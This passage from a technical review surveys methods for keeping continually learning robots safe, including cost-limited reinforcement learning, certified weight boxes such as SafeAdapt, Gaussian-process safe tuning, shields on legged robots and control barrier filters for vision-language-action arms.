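| PPO with multiplier | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

No method did well on everything. CPPO-PID tipped the mug least but almost never finished a task, which also explains its forgetting score, since it had learned almost nothing that it could forget. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests ways of making robot policies safer without retraining them, notes that a low cost can mean either a safer path or an attempt that ended early, so cost has to be read together with task completion. The costs in the table also vary widely. PPO's standard deviation across runs and tasks was 245,724, more than twice its average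 cost, so small differences are not a reliable basis for ranking the methods.

CPO looks like the best compromise, but its cost jumped when the arm first switched from the faucet to the button, and again on the second switch to the button, even though the arm had already practised that task around the same kind of mug. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the policy forgot the safety constraint when the reward changed. Their forgetting score could not have revealed this because it tracks only success, and an acceptance test that measured only success would also miss it.

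### Why the two proposals fell short

Safe EWC avoided the jump, but its arm completed only 3% of the faucet tasks, 39% of the button tasks and none of the drawer tasks. The likely reason is the fixed penalty that Achiam and colleagues had warned about. The penalty's weight was 5 on all three robots, although their costs are in different units. A runner loses 5 points for each step of speeding, while the arm loses 450 for each step with the mug on its side. With that penalty, the arm scores best by keeping well away from the mug, which is between it and the faucet, button or drawer it has to reach.

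The limit of 25 may also have made the other methods overly cautious. Coursey and colleagues kept that number for the arm partly because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed tolerable. But they define the limit as applying to the cost summed over time, so a mug tilted one degree for a whole attempt would exceed it several times over.

They also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. On the half-cheetah this gave a reward of 2,036.6 and a cost of 6,422.6, which match plain PPO with EWC to the last digit. They suggest that the penalty may have been too weak, but the exact match suggests that it had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss doesn't change how training adjusts the weights.

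Cost-Fisher EWC was roughly as unsafe as having no safeguard. It loosens the protection on weights that were active when things went wrong, but nothing in its reward favours safer behaviour. When the next task rewards speed, the robot can learn to speed again. *SafeAdapt* (2026) found in small grid worlds that ordinary EWC can also lose safe behaviour completely, and proposes certified limits on the weights instead.

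### A real arm that kept learning

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Josifovski, Gu and colleagues combined EWC with a cost limit on a real KUKA industrial arm. They first trained a policy in simulation, varying joint stiffness and sensor noise widely enough that the real arm should fall within the range. They then measured which weights mattered and continued training on the real arm with a cost limit one tenth as high.

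Their algorithm has no multiplier. Each update improves only the reward when cost is well below the limit, reduces only the cost when it is well above, and does both in a narrow band around the limit. If the two goals require conflicting changes to the weights, the algorithm removes from each change the part that works against the other goal.

In the first task, the arm used two joints to reach a target and stay there. It incurred a cost when a joint reached its rotation limit, which also ended the attempt. The arm practised on one of four targets at a time, for ten updates of ten attempts each. The researchers compared five strategies: no further learning, learning from reward alone (with and without EWC), and learning from both reward and cost (with and without EWC).

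When trained on reward alone, with or without EWC, the arm learned to speed up, overshoot and hit its joint limits, and it did not recover during the experiment. With the cost limit but no EWC, it adapted quickly to the current target but did worse on the others. Only the cost limit and EWC together improved the overall score, which combines reward and cost, across all four targets. But where the original policy was already performing badly, EWC slowed the change to a safe one, because it preserved the policy's faults along with its skills.

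The second task was to grasp a five-centimetre box on a stand without hitting the stand. After 100 attempts of up to 20 seconds each, or about half an hour of movement, the success rate on the real arm had risen from 20% to 60% and the average cost had fallen from 0.1 to zero. The success rates come from five trained policies and change in steps of 20 percentage points, so each may be based on as few as five grasps.

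This is the best evidence here that a physical robot can go on learning under a cost limit. Simple safeguards outside the learning let the arm exceed that limit while it was still learning to stay within it. The arm stopped on any collision, and the researchers set its joint limits ten degrees short of the mechanical ones. Josifovski and colleagues assume that any later change in the arm will stay within the range they simulated, and their system cannot yet detect when that assumption fails.

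### Cost limits for a household robot

The networks in these experiments are tiny: the KUKA arm's has two hidden layers of 64 units. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a cost limit to a vision-language-action model. They started from SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitation, and trained it further in simulated homes. The simulator drew on 150,000 generated houses and more than 800,000 object models. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence.

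The first version of the paper, from March 2025, defines two costs. The first is 1 for any step in which the robot hits something that could damage it. The second is 1 when the robot disturbs an object it should have left alone, or 2 when it disturbs several at once. A later version groups the hazards into five kinds: tight corners, obstacles the robot has seen but can no longer see, fragile items crowded together, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

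The experimenters first trained the same model with FLaRe, a method that optimizes only task success. They set each cost limit at 20% of FLaRe's final cost and enforced it with a Lagrange multiplier. They also tried FLaRe with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost per attempt.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty | Cost limit | SafeVLA |
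|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 2.5 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 1.4 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 8.7 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA met every limit, cut the combined cost by 84% and succeeded slightly more often. On the finding task, tightening the limit from 50% to 20% of FLaRe's cost lowered success only from 86.8% to 86.5%, but tightening it to 10% lowered success to 82.2%.

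A limit set as a share of an unsafe policy's cost can still be high. On the hardest task, SafeVLA's robot averaged about eight units of cost per attempt and was within its limit. That limit applied to the homes used in training, and when the experimenters changed the colours in the scene, the collision cost on that task rose from 7.9 to 14.5, well above the limit for all costs together. Zhang and colleagues present the colour tests as evidence of robustness, and success held up well, at 60.2%. But the higher collision cost matters because a fleet robot will meet unfamiliar décor in its first new home.

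SafeVLA's policy is frozen after training, so the experiment does not show whether the safe behaviour survives later updates. All the results in the first version come from simulation, and the authors expected real robots to also need physical barriers or filters on their actions.

### One disaster in 1,800 attempts

A limit on the average cost barely constrains the worst case. If the arm knocks the mug flat at the start of a 500-step attempt and leaves it there, the attempt costs 45,000 without discounting. A policy that did this once in 1,800 attempts and incurred no cost in the others would average exactly 25 and satisfy the limit. That may be acceptable for spilled coffee, but it would not be if the cost stood for the force of a blow to a person.

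Zhang and colleagues began with the stricter goal that no attempt should incur any cost. They found that reinforcement learning could not solve that version directly, so they limited the average cost instead. This also helped with the worst cases. In one test environment, FLaRe's worst attempt had a cost of 358, while none of SafeVLA's exceeded about 10. Rare disasters could still go unseen in testing, because 200 attempts without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 1.5%.

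Risk-sensitive methods limit the cost of the worst outcomes instead of the average cost. Achiam and colleagues cite work by Chow and colleagues from 2015 that constrains risk by percentile. One such measure is the average cost of the worst 1% of attempts. For the policy that knocks the mug to the floor once in 1,800 attempts, that figure is 2,500, a hundred times the limit, so the method would reject the policy. The difficulty is that a learner has to see rare disasters, or simulate them accurately, before it can estimate the cost of the worst attempts.

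Another approach estimates whether the robot can still avoid harm from each state. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a model to do this, using a branch of control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In states where the model estimates that the robot can stay safe, training maximizes reward. Near the edge of that region, the robot is trained to recover instead, so a large reward cannot offset a small increase in danger. Across five benchmarks, the method reduced cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. A related method, SORL, estimates the probability of a future failure, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026).

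These are real improvements in an average, but the estimates come from learned models and can be wrong about situations unlike those in training. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training like SafeVLA's doesn't enforce a boundary while the robot runs, and proposes adding a layer that does, a form of runtime shield.

### Breaking the limit while learning it

With a Lagrange multiplier, only the final policy has to satisfy the limit. This is reasonable for a policy that trains in a laboratory and then stays frozen, but a robot that learns throughout its working life has no final policy. Every new task or repaired joint can make it exceed the limit again while it learns, as the arm's repeated spikes suggest. Some of the resulting harm is permanent because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a failed physical trial cannot simply be rerun or rolled back.

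The usual solution is to let the robot make its mistakes where they do no harm. SafeVLA used simulated homes, and Josifovski and colleagues did most of their training in simulation before tightening the limit for the real arm. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a learned video model that predicts the results and cost of the robot's actions. This approach suits central learning followed by an acceptance test, but not the AgiBot loop as published, in which working robots run each intermediate policy. Such a fleet would need CPO's approach of keeping every update near the limit, but CPO's cost on the simulated arm still jumped when the task changed.

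### A cost for every skill

Somebody has to define each cost in advance. The mug was safe only to the extent that an experimenter had thought to measure its tilt and had chosen a limit. If the same arm learned to pour coffee, the old cost would penalize it for tilting the mug, which pouring requires. For a robot with open-ended skills, defining costs in advance is the hardest of the problems.

General costs help because they apply to many tasks without changes. SafeVLA's rule against disturbing unrelated objects is one example, and a limit on contact force would be another. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints do not depend on the instruction, so the same rule applies when a robot is told to tidy a table, which requires disturbing objects. They also set each limit from the cost of an existing policy, and a new skill has no existing policy.

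A single limit on the average cost across all skills could also hide a dangerous skill. If 99 of every 100 jobs have a cost of zero and the other has a cost of 2,000, the average is 20, which is within a limit of 25. Adding harmless skills would therefore let a dangerous one pass by lowering the average. Separate limits for each skill prevent this, but every new skill then needs its own limit, and somebody has to test each limit.

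*ShieldVLA* partly automates the labelling of costs. A vision-language model scores the robot's behaviour against a written rubric, and training uses those scores instead of hand-labelled costs. This could keep up with a growing list of skills far better than an engineer writing formulas. But the robot also learns the scoring model's mistakes about what is safe, and nobody may yet have checked the scores for a new skill.

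## Proving an update safe before it is tried

A robot can exceed a cost limit while it is learning, but certification has to succeed before any robot runs the update. The alternative is to test each change by experiment, which Zhou and colleagues point out is slow on real robots because it takes repeated trials under noisy conditions. A proof avoids these trials, but its guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true.

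### Thirty flights without a crash

An early example is statistical. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the controller of a small four-rotor drone by flying it. The controller chose the drone's tilt using two adjustable numbers:

tilt = k₁ · (position error) + k₂ · (velocity)

With the starting pair, −0.4 and −0.4, the drone was stable but flew badly. The experimenters wanted to find the best of 10,000 pairs, some of which were certain to crash the drone.

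They modelled performance with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ for each untried pair and a standard deviation σ for its uncertainty. The model assumes that similar pairs perform similarly, so σ is small near pairs the drone has already flown and large far from them. The drone could try a pair only if

μ − 2σ ≥ threshold

The threshold was slightly below the starting controller's performance, since no new pair could have qualified at exactly that level. Here is one step with invented numbers and a threshold of 0:

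| Pair | Prediction μ | σ | Pessimistic value μ − 2σ | Optimistic value μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 5 | −1 | 19 |

C has the best prediction, but its pessimistic value is too low for the drone to try it. A and B are both allowed, and either could turn out to be the best. The drone flies B because B's performance is less certain, so the flight will provide more information. If B does well, the estimate for the nearby pair C might change to 8 with a σ of 3. C's pessimistic value would then be 2, and the drone could try it.

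The real drone made 30 five-second flights and ended with a fast, smooth controller. No flight fell below the threshold. An ordinary optimizer of the same type would have started with the pair 0.1 and 0.1, which is unstable.

If the model is right, a pair exactly at the limit has a 2.3% chance of falling below the threshold. Thirty such flights would produce 0.7 bad ones on average, so the clean record is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it. The method also relies on the experimenters' judgement of how quickly performance changes from one pair to the next. It searches a grid, and with 100 values for each number, adding a third number would raise the total from 10,000 combinations to a million. The grid would be far larger for a neural network, which has at least thousands of weights.

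### A box of safe weights

*SafeAdapt*, by Maksim Anisimov, Francesco Belardinelli and Matthew Wicker at Imperial College London, certifies a whole region of network weights in advance. Later training may set the weights anywhere inside that region. The method starts from a policy that is safe on an old task and adapts it to a new one.

The tests use two simple computer games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, the player collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. The holes or apples are in different places in the new task.

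In the first phase, for each state in the old task, the software labels every action that could cause harm on the next step. It works out the labels from a rule that engineers supply, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe". It ignores states in which every action is safe.

The second phase finds the box. Write θ_i for weight i of the old policy and α_i for the distance it may move. The software looks for the largest box

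θ_i − α_i ≤ new weight i ≤ θ_i + α_i

in which every policy picks a safe action in every labelled state. The policy gives each action a probability, and in use the player takes the most probable one. If no labelled state has more than m safe actions, the software requires the safe actions in each of these states to have a combined probability above m/(m + 1).

If three of four actions are safe, the test requires their combined probability to exceed 3/4. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/4, and the unsafe action has less than 1/4, so the most probable action is safe. The test is stricter than necessary. A policy that gives one safe action 25% and four unsafe actions 18.75% each would choose the safe action but fail the test.

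The third phase is ordinary reinforcement learning on the new task, except that after each training step the software clips any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. If a weight started at 0.50 and may move by up to 0.03, a proposed value of 0.58 becomes 0.53. The guarantee for the old task depends only on where the weights end up, so it holds even if the new training data is poor and the new reward is badly chosen.

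### Checking every policy in the box at once

A box contains infinitely many policies, so the software can't check them one by one. It uses interval bound propagation, which runs the network's arithmetic on ranges instead of single numbers.

Suppose a robot chooses between braking and going. From a sensor reading x, it computes h = w₁ · x. It scores braking at w₂ · h and going at 2h, then picks the action with the higher score. With x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, braking wins by 3 to 2. The table shows what happens when the weights w₁ and w₂ may vary.

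| w₁ | w₂ | h | Braking score | Going score | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 2.52 to 3.52 | 1.8 to 2.2 | Yes |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.24 to 3.84 | 1.6 to 2.4 | No |

In the first box, the lowest braking score is above the highest going score, so every policy in it brakes. In the second, the ranges overlap, so the check fails. Yet every policy in the second box also brakes, because w₂ is always above 2 and both scores use the same h. The calculation doesn't keep h the same in both scores, so it compares a braking score based on h = 0.8 with a going score based on h = 1.2.

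This kind of error can make the method reject a safe box, but never accept an unsafe one. In a deep network, the errors build up from layer to layer, so the software has to shrink the box.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used interval bound propagation to check slightly altered inputs, with the weights fixed. This took about as much computation as running the network twice. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) report that checking ranges of weights takes at most as much computation as four runs. *SafeAdapt* builds on the box method they developed.

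### Results on the ice and among the apples

The experimenters compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to important weights without forbidding them. The results are averages over ten training runs. The second column gives the share of labelled states in which the policy chose a safe action, and the third gives the share of attempts at the old task without an unsafe move.

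| Game and method | Safe choices, old task | Safe attempts, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
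| EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, unconstrained training made only 12% of the choices bad, but nine in ten attempts ended in a hole because one bad choice on the route is enough to cause a fall. SafeAdapt prevented these falls and did just as well on the new task.

The Poisoned Apple result is weaker evidence. None of the methods' policies ate a poisoned apple in the old task, so the certificate corrected choices only in states that the policies never reached from the usual start. Those choices could still matter for a real robot, which someone might push off its usual path. The box kept SafeAdapt's policy safe in the old task, but the policy lost more than half of its reward there.

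On larger versions of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt stayed fully safe on the old task, but its success on the new task fell from 100% to 88% on an 8×8 grid. The paper reports ten runs for that grid too, but ten runs cannot give a success rate of 88%, while seven successes in eight runs would round to 88%.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees that, for every set of weights in the box, the most probable action in each labelled state of the old task is one labelled safe. This holds after every training step, provided that the states and actions are finite and fully listed, the labels are correct, every state has at least one safe action, and the starting policy already passes the test. The player must also always take the most probable action.

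The new task has no such guarantee. Its holes are in new, unlabelled places, and the player can fall into them while learning. The box also may not contain a policy that can do the new task.

The condition on choosing actions excludes the way reinforcement learning usually explores, which is to pick actions at random according to their probabilities. A player exploring this way while still practising the old task could make an unsafe move even with certified weights. The AgiBot policy that Wang and colleagues trained starts each movement from random noise, so the theorem would not apply to it as it stands.

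The labels also cover only the next step. On a grid the player can stop immediately, but an arm swinging a full pan may lose the ability to avoid a collision well before it happens. *SafeAdapt* suggests deriving the labels from a shield, which can account for longer sequences of actions.

### From thousands of weights to billions

The Frozen Lake network has about 5,600 weights and the Poisoned Apple network about 73,000, while large vision-language-action models have billions. The number of possible inputs differs even more, since a 4×4 grid has 16 positions to label and a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 256^10,000 possible values.

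Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid listing every input by checking a random sample of N cases and adding a margin for error. For a permitted failure rate δ, the worst failure rate that the calculation allows anywhere in the box must satisfy

measured rate ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where β is the accepted chance that the sample misleads. With 1,000 cases and β at 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. That may do for sorting pictures, but certifying a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with this formula would take about 150 million cases without a single failure. Bounds designed for rare events need far fewer, around 30,000. Either way, the sample has to come from the conditions in which the robot will work, and those can change.

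Deep networks are harder to certify because their early layers contribute most to the uncertainty, so the box leaves those layers almost no room to change. For an 18-layer image classifier and several commercial language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze nearly all of each network and certified changes only at the output end. The certified models classified images, hate speech, and product or social media sentiment, and none controlled a machine.

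A robot maker could try dividing its policy the same way. Wang and colleagues already froze the part of their policy that interprets images and language. But the part they trained refines each movement over repeated passes, and the ranges would probably widen with every pass.

Computing time is less of an obstacle. Finding the box took 13 seconds on a small digit-recognition network. The full procedure for two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

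Developers can also train a network to be easier to certify. Gowal and colleagues included the bounds in the training objective, which produced networks with tighter bounds. Even so, their largest network, which classified small photographs, was guaranteed to be correct under tiny changes to the image for only about 6% of them.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train a controller together with a certificate that the system's possible paths converge over time. They chose this partly because exact checking is hard to scale to deeper networks and systems with many state variables. Convergence helps keep a machine stable but does not by itself keep it away from a person. This training also suits a new, small controller better than a large network that someone else has already trained.

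### Reusing the last proof

A developer can also train without confining training to a box, then verify the finished version. A complete verifier either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. It first calculates bounds for the whole problem. If they are too loose, it splits the problem into two cases, such as a particular neuron being active or inactive. The bounds are tighter within each case, and the verifier keeps splitting until it has settled every case. With n such neurons, there can be 2ⁿ cases.

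Verifiers normally start again after every update. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save the tree of cases used to verify the old network and reuse it for the new one. In their example, verifying a network with four hidden neurons takes nine bound calculations. After a small change to its weights, starting again would take another nine, but reusing the old tree without its least helpful splits takes three. In larger tests, the average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

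In the worst case, each extra neuron doubles the number of cases to check, so a 2.4-fold speed-up offsets little more than one additional neuron. The method also works only if the two networks have the same structure and similar weights. According to *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), many old results no longer carry over after a large modification. Reusing them therefore helps most with minor repairs and least when a robot has learned something substantially new.

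*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls incremental verification an emerging technique. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses results between different questions about one unchanged network, so it could help when a safety rule changes but not when the policy is updated.

The box is more practical for frequent updates because clipping the weights takes almost no time, whereas a verifier has to finish before each release, and AgiBot's robots received new versions within about a minute. But verification after training can approve a good update that a conservative box would have ruled out.

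### Updates that carry their own proofs

Another approach is to prove that the rules limiting the network's choices are safe, without verifying the network itself. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) describe the machine's movement with equations, derive rules for which actions are allowed, and check the proof with a theorem prover. The learned policy then picks among the allowed actions.

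A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop, where B is its braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a B of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. If B is measured at only 5 on a wet road, the car needs 40 metres. An update that corrects B changes the equations, the braking rule and the proof together, so the new rule has its own proof.

When engineers are unsure which equations describe how a car behaves, they can give it several candidate models, and the car takes only actions that are safe under all of them. The car drops any model that its observations contradict, which usually leaves it more actions to choose from. The method is provably safe if one of the starting models is accurate and the car always has an allowed action. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where the car's response to commands was uncertain, the method had no crashes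 in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method with a single model had 204.

The size of the network doesn't matter, because the proof does not depend on its weights. But someone has to write equations that cover the true behavior of whatever the robot will meet. That is feasible for a braking car but much harder for a robot folding laundry beside a toddler. *SafeAdapt* also objects that filtering actions can hide that the underlying policy has lost the safe behavior it had learned.

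### When the list of skills keeps growing

A certificate for an old skill remains valid whatever the robot learns next, as long as the weights stay in the box. None of the cost-limit methods offers this guarantee. But each new skill needs its own labels and its own box, and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap. If one skill allows a weight between 0.47 and 0.53 and another between 0.51 and 0.58, only 0.51 to 0.53 remains. More skills can only narrow that range, and the basic algorithm of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues stops when no overlap is left. They can recover some of the lost range by computing a new box around the current weights, but this requires stored examples of the earlier tasks.

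A box covers only weights, so updates to a robot's memory or control code need a separate check.

The best box also depends on what the robot will learn next, because it should leave room to change the weights that the new task needs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the second task was 20%. Freezing the weights that mattered most to the first task raised it to 39% at best. When the software had sample data from the second task while shaping the box, accuracy reached 73%. A maker can supply such data for a planned skill, but not for one that a customer decides to teach the robot later.

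## A shield around a walking robot that learns

Unlike certified weights or a cost limit, a shield leaves the policy free to change and acts only on the robot's next action, so it can still protect the robot after an update. Legged robots are a hard test of this approach because they can fall at any moment, and switching them off makes them fall.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of such a shield on a real four-legged robot, the 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1. The team, mostly from Google Research, had the robot learn new ways of walking by reinforcement learning, with a backup controller ready to take over if it was about to fall.

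### When the backup took over

Two controllers shared the robot. The learner was the policy in training. The other, the recovery policy, had the single aim of bringing the robot back to a balanced stand. It took over when any of these conditions held:

- The body was lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30.
- The body leaned more than 15 degrees in any direction.
- The robot slid sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second.
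- The body rolled faster than about 29 degrees per second.

The experimenters counted a fall when the body dropped below 10 centimetres, so the recovery policy had some room to work in.

If the learner regained control as soon as the takeover conditions cleared, control would switch rapidly back and forth. To prevent this, under the full rule the software first uses a simplified physics model of the robot's body to predict the next w steps with the learner in charge. If any predicted state meets a takeover condition, the recovery policy keeps control. Each step lasts 0.016 seconds, so the standard setting of ten steps covers 0.16 seconds.

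The real robot had too little computing power for the look-ahead, so the team switched it off and let each recovery last one second instead. They also replaced the neural network used as the recovery policy in simulation with a conventional controller, which worked better on the real robot. They suggest that the controller was less sensitive to differences between simulation and reality because it had fewer settings to tune.

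The software subtracted 1 from the learner's reward whenever the recovery policy was in control, which gave the learner an incentive to avoid states where the robot needed rescuing.

### The falls and the gains

The real robot practised three tasks: walking with less energy, walking with its left and right feet placed close together (the "catwalk"), and balancing on two diagonally opposite feet. The last column gives the share of steps under the recovery policy.

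| Task | Practice | Falls | Result | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot | 20%, falling to nearly 0 |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal | 6.8% in the first round |
| Two-leg balance | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | Up to four hops, compared with two before | 82.5%, falling to 67.5% |

These times add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives 115. The two tasks without a fall lasted 74 minutes in total. If falls happen at a constant rate, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with falls as often as once every 25 minutes. This is a good result for a small robot in a laboratory, but it is little evidence of how the robot would do over a year of work.

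The hardware tests also lacked a full comparison because most competing methods could not complete the ten attempts needed for a single update without falling. Yang and colleagues did run Recovery RL, an earlier method in which a neural network estimates the danger and triggers the backup. In the first round of catwalk training, neither method had a fall, but Recovery RL's backup controlled 75.6% of the steps, which left its learner little chance to practise.

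The simulations give a clearer picture of what the switching rule contributed. These results are for the catwalk, over 13,600 training attempts:

| Switching rule | Falls | Steps under recovery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 10 steps ahead | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 steps ahead | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| 10 steps ahead, strictest takeover conditions | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
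| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking further ahead prevented more falls than tightening the conditions did, and it reduced the reward much less. However, the real robot could not benefit from looking further ahead.

The robot fell more often in two other simulated tasks, in 7.2% of attempts at balancing on two legs and 9.5% of attempts at pacing, a gait in which the legs on each side move together. The recovery policy used a different gait, and the sudden change made the pacing robot wobble, so a recovery policy that works for one skill can work poorly for another.

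Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much task performance the robot loses when the physics model is wrong, but not on the number of falls. They acknowledge that the recovery policy sometimes failed to save the robot, because of flaws in that policy and in the takeover conditions.

Later work has kept the two-controller design but often moved the learning back into simulation. In *Agile But Safe* (2024), He and colleagues paired a fast running policy with a recovery policy for avoiding obstacles, and trained a network to decide when to switch. They trained all three in simulation before putting them on a real four-legged robot. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) proposes a safety filter for four-legged robots in unknown surroundings. Such work makes walking robots safer in use but adds little evidence about robots that keep learning after deployment.

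### A simple controller behind a complex one

Pairing a capable controller with a trusted one is older than robot learning. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), in which a complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple and well-verified one serves as the backup, and a small decision module switches between them. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

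The decision module must switch to the simple controller before the machine leaves the recoverable region, meaning the states from which that controller can still keep the machine safe. Suppose a warehouse cart travels at 2 metres per second and its simple controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The cart needs 1 metre to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the module has to switch 1.2 metres from an obstacle.

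As in Fulton and Platzer's method, nobody has to verify the complex controller, so it can change every day. The evidence covers the backup and the switch, which stay the same. Yang and colleagues used the same structure but had no proof. They based their takeover conditions partly on balance theory, then adjusted them on the real robot while it moved at random.

### Working backwards from the accident

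A logical shield calculates the recoverable region instead of estimating it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues start from a simplified model of the surroundings and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. The software treats everything outside the robot's control as an opponent. It works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which this opponent could force a violation. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to one of those states.

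Suppose a delivery cart is approaching a staircase along a row of floor squares. It can move 0, 1 or 2 squares per step, and its speed can change by only one square per step. It is moving at speed 2 with two free squares left. If it keeps that speed, it reaches the last free square on this step, but on the next step it can slow only to speed 1, and it falls. A check of only the first step would allow the move. The logical shield blocks it and makes the cart slow to speed 1 now, so that it can stop on the following step.

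The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, the guarantee holds from the first day of training, as long as the model is right.

The number of possible states limits this method. A robot with 12 joints, each described by only ten positions, has a trillion possible postures, even without counting speeds or objects. Logical shields are therefore better suited to decisions with few options, such as whether a robot may enter a room, than to controlling an arm.

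### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A control barrier function replaces the list of states with a formula. It assigns each state a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The shield then limits how fast h may fall. Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.2 metres from a person:

h = distance − 0.2

dh/dt ≥ −2h

The second line says that the safety margin may shrink by at most twice its current size per second. At 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still, h is 0.3, so the arm may approach at no more than 0.6 metres per second. The allowed speed falls as the arm gets closer and reaches zero at the boundary. If the person is moving towards the arm, the arm has to make up for it:

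| Distance | Fastest approach, person still | Person approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.6 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s | Arm must retreat at 0.3 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | Arm must retreat at 0.5 m/s |

Many commands will satisfy the rule, and the shield picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −2h

Suppose a person is standing still half a metre from the robot. If the policy commands 0.9 metres per second towards the person and 0.2 metres per second sideways, the shield reduces the speed towards the person to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The shield does not alter commands that already obey the rule.

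The factor 2 is a design choice. *VLSA* uses 10, which would permit 3 metres per second in the same position. That may be reasonable for a slow arm among cartons and cups, but it leaves little time to react to a person. The rule also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly, so a heavy arm needs a formula that includes its braking distance.

### Filters on general-purpose robot arms

Since late 2025, researchers have added such filters to vision-language-action models. The *VLSA* system first uses a separate vision-language model to identify the obstacle that matters most, given the scene and the instruction. An object detector then finds that obstacle in the camera images. The software encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper each in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and keeps the two ellipsoids apart. The distance between ellipsoids is easy to calculate.

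*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the filter to the wrist and forearm, using five ellipsoids. The extended filter also follows a moving hazard by tracking points on its surface from one camera image to the next. Both projects filtered the same policy, π0.5, in simulation. They counted a collision when the hazard ended up out of place, with a threshold of one millimetre in Agarwal's tests. On the real arm, an observer recorded any touch.

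| Test | Collisions without filter | With filter | Task success without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA*, still hazards | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal, still hazards | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Agarwal, six patterns of hazard motion | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
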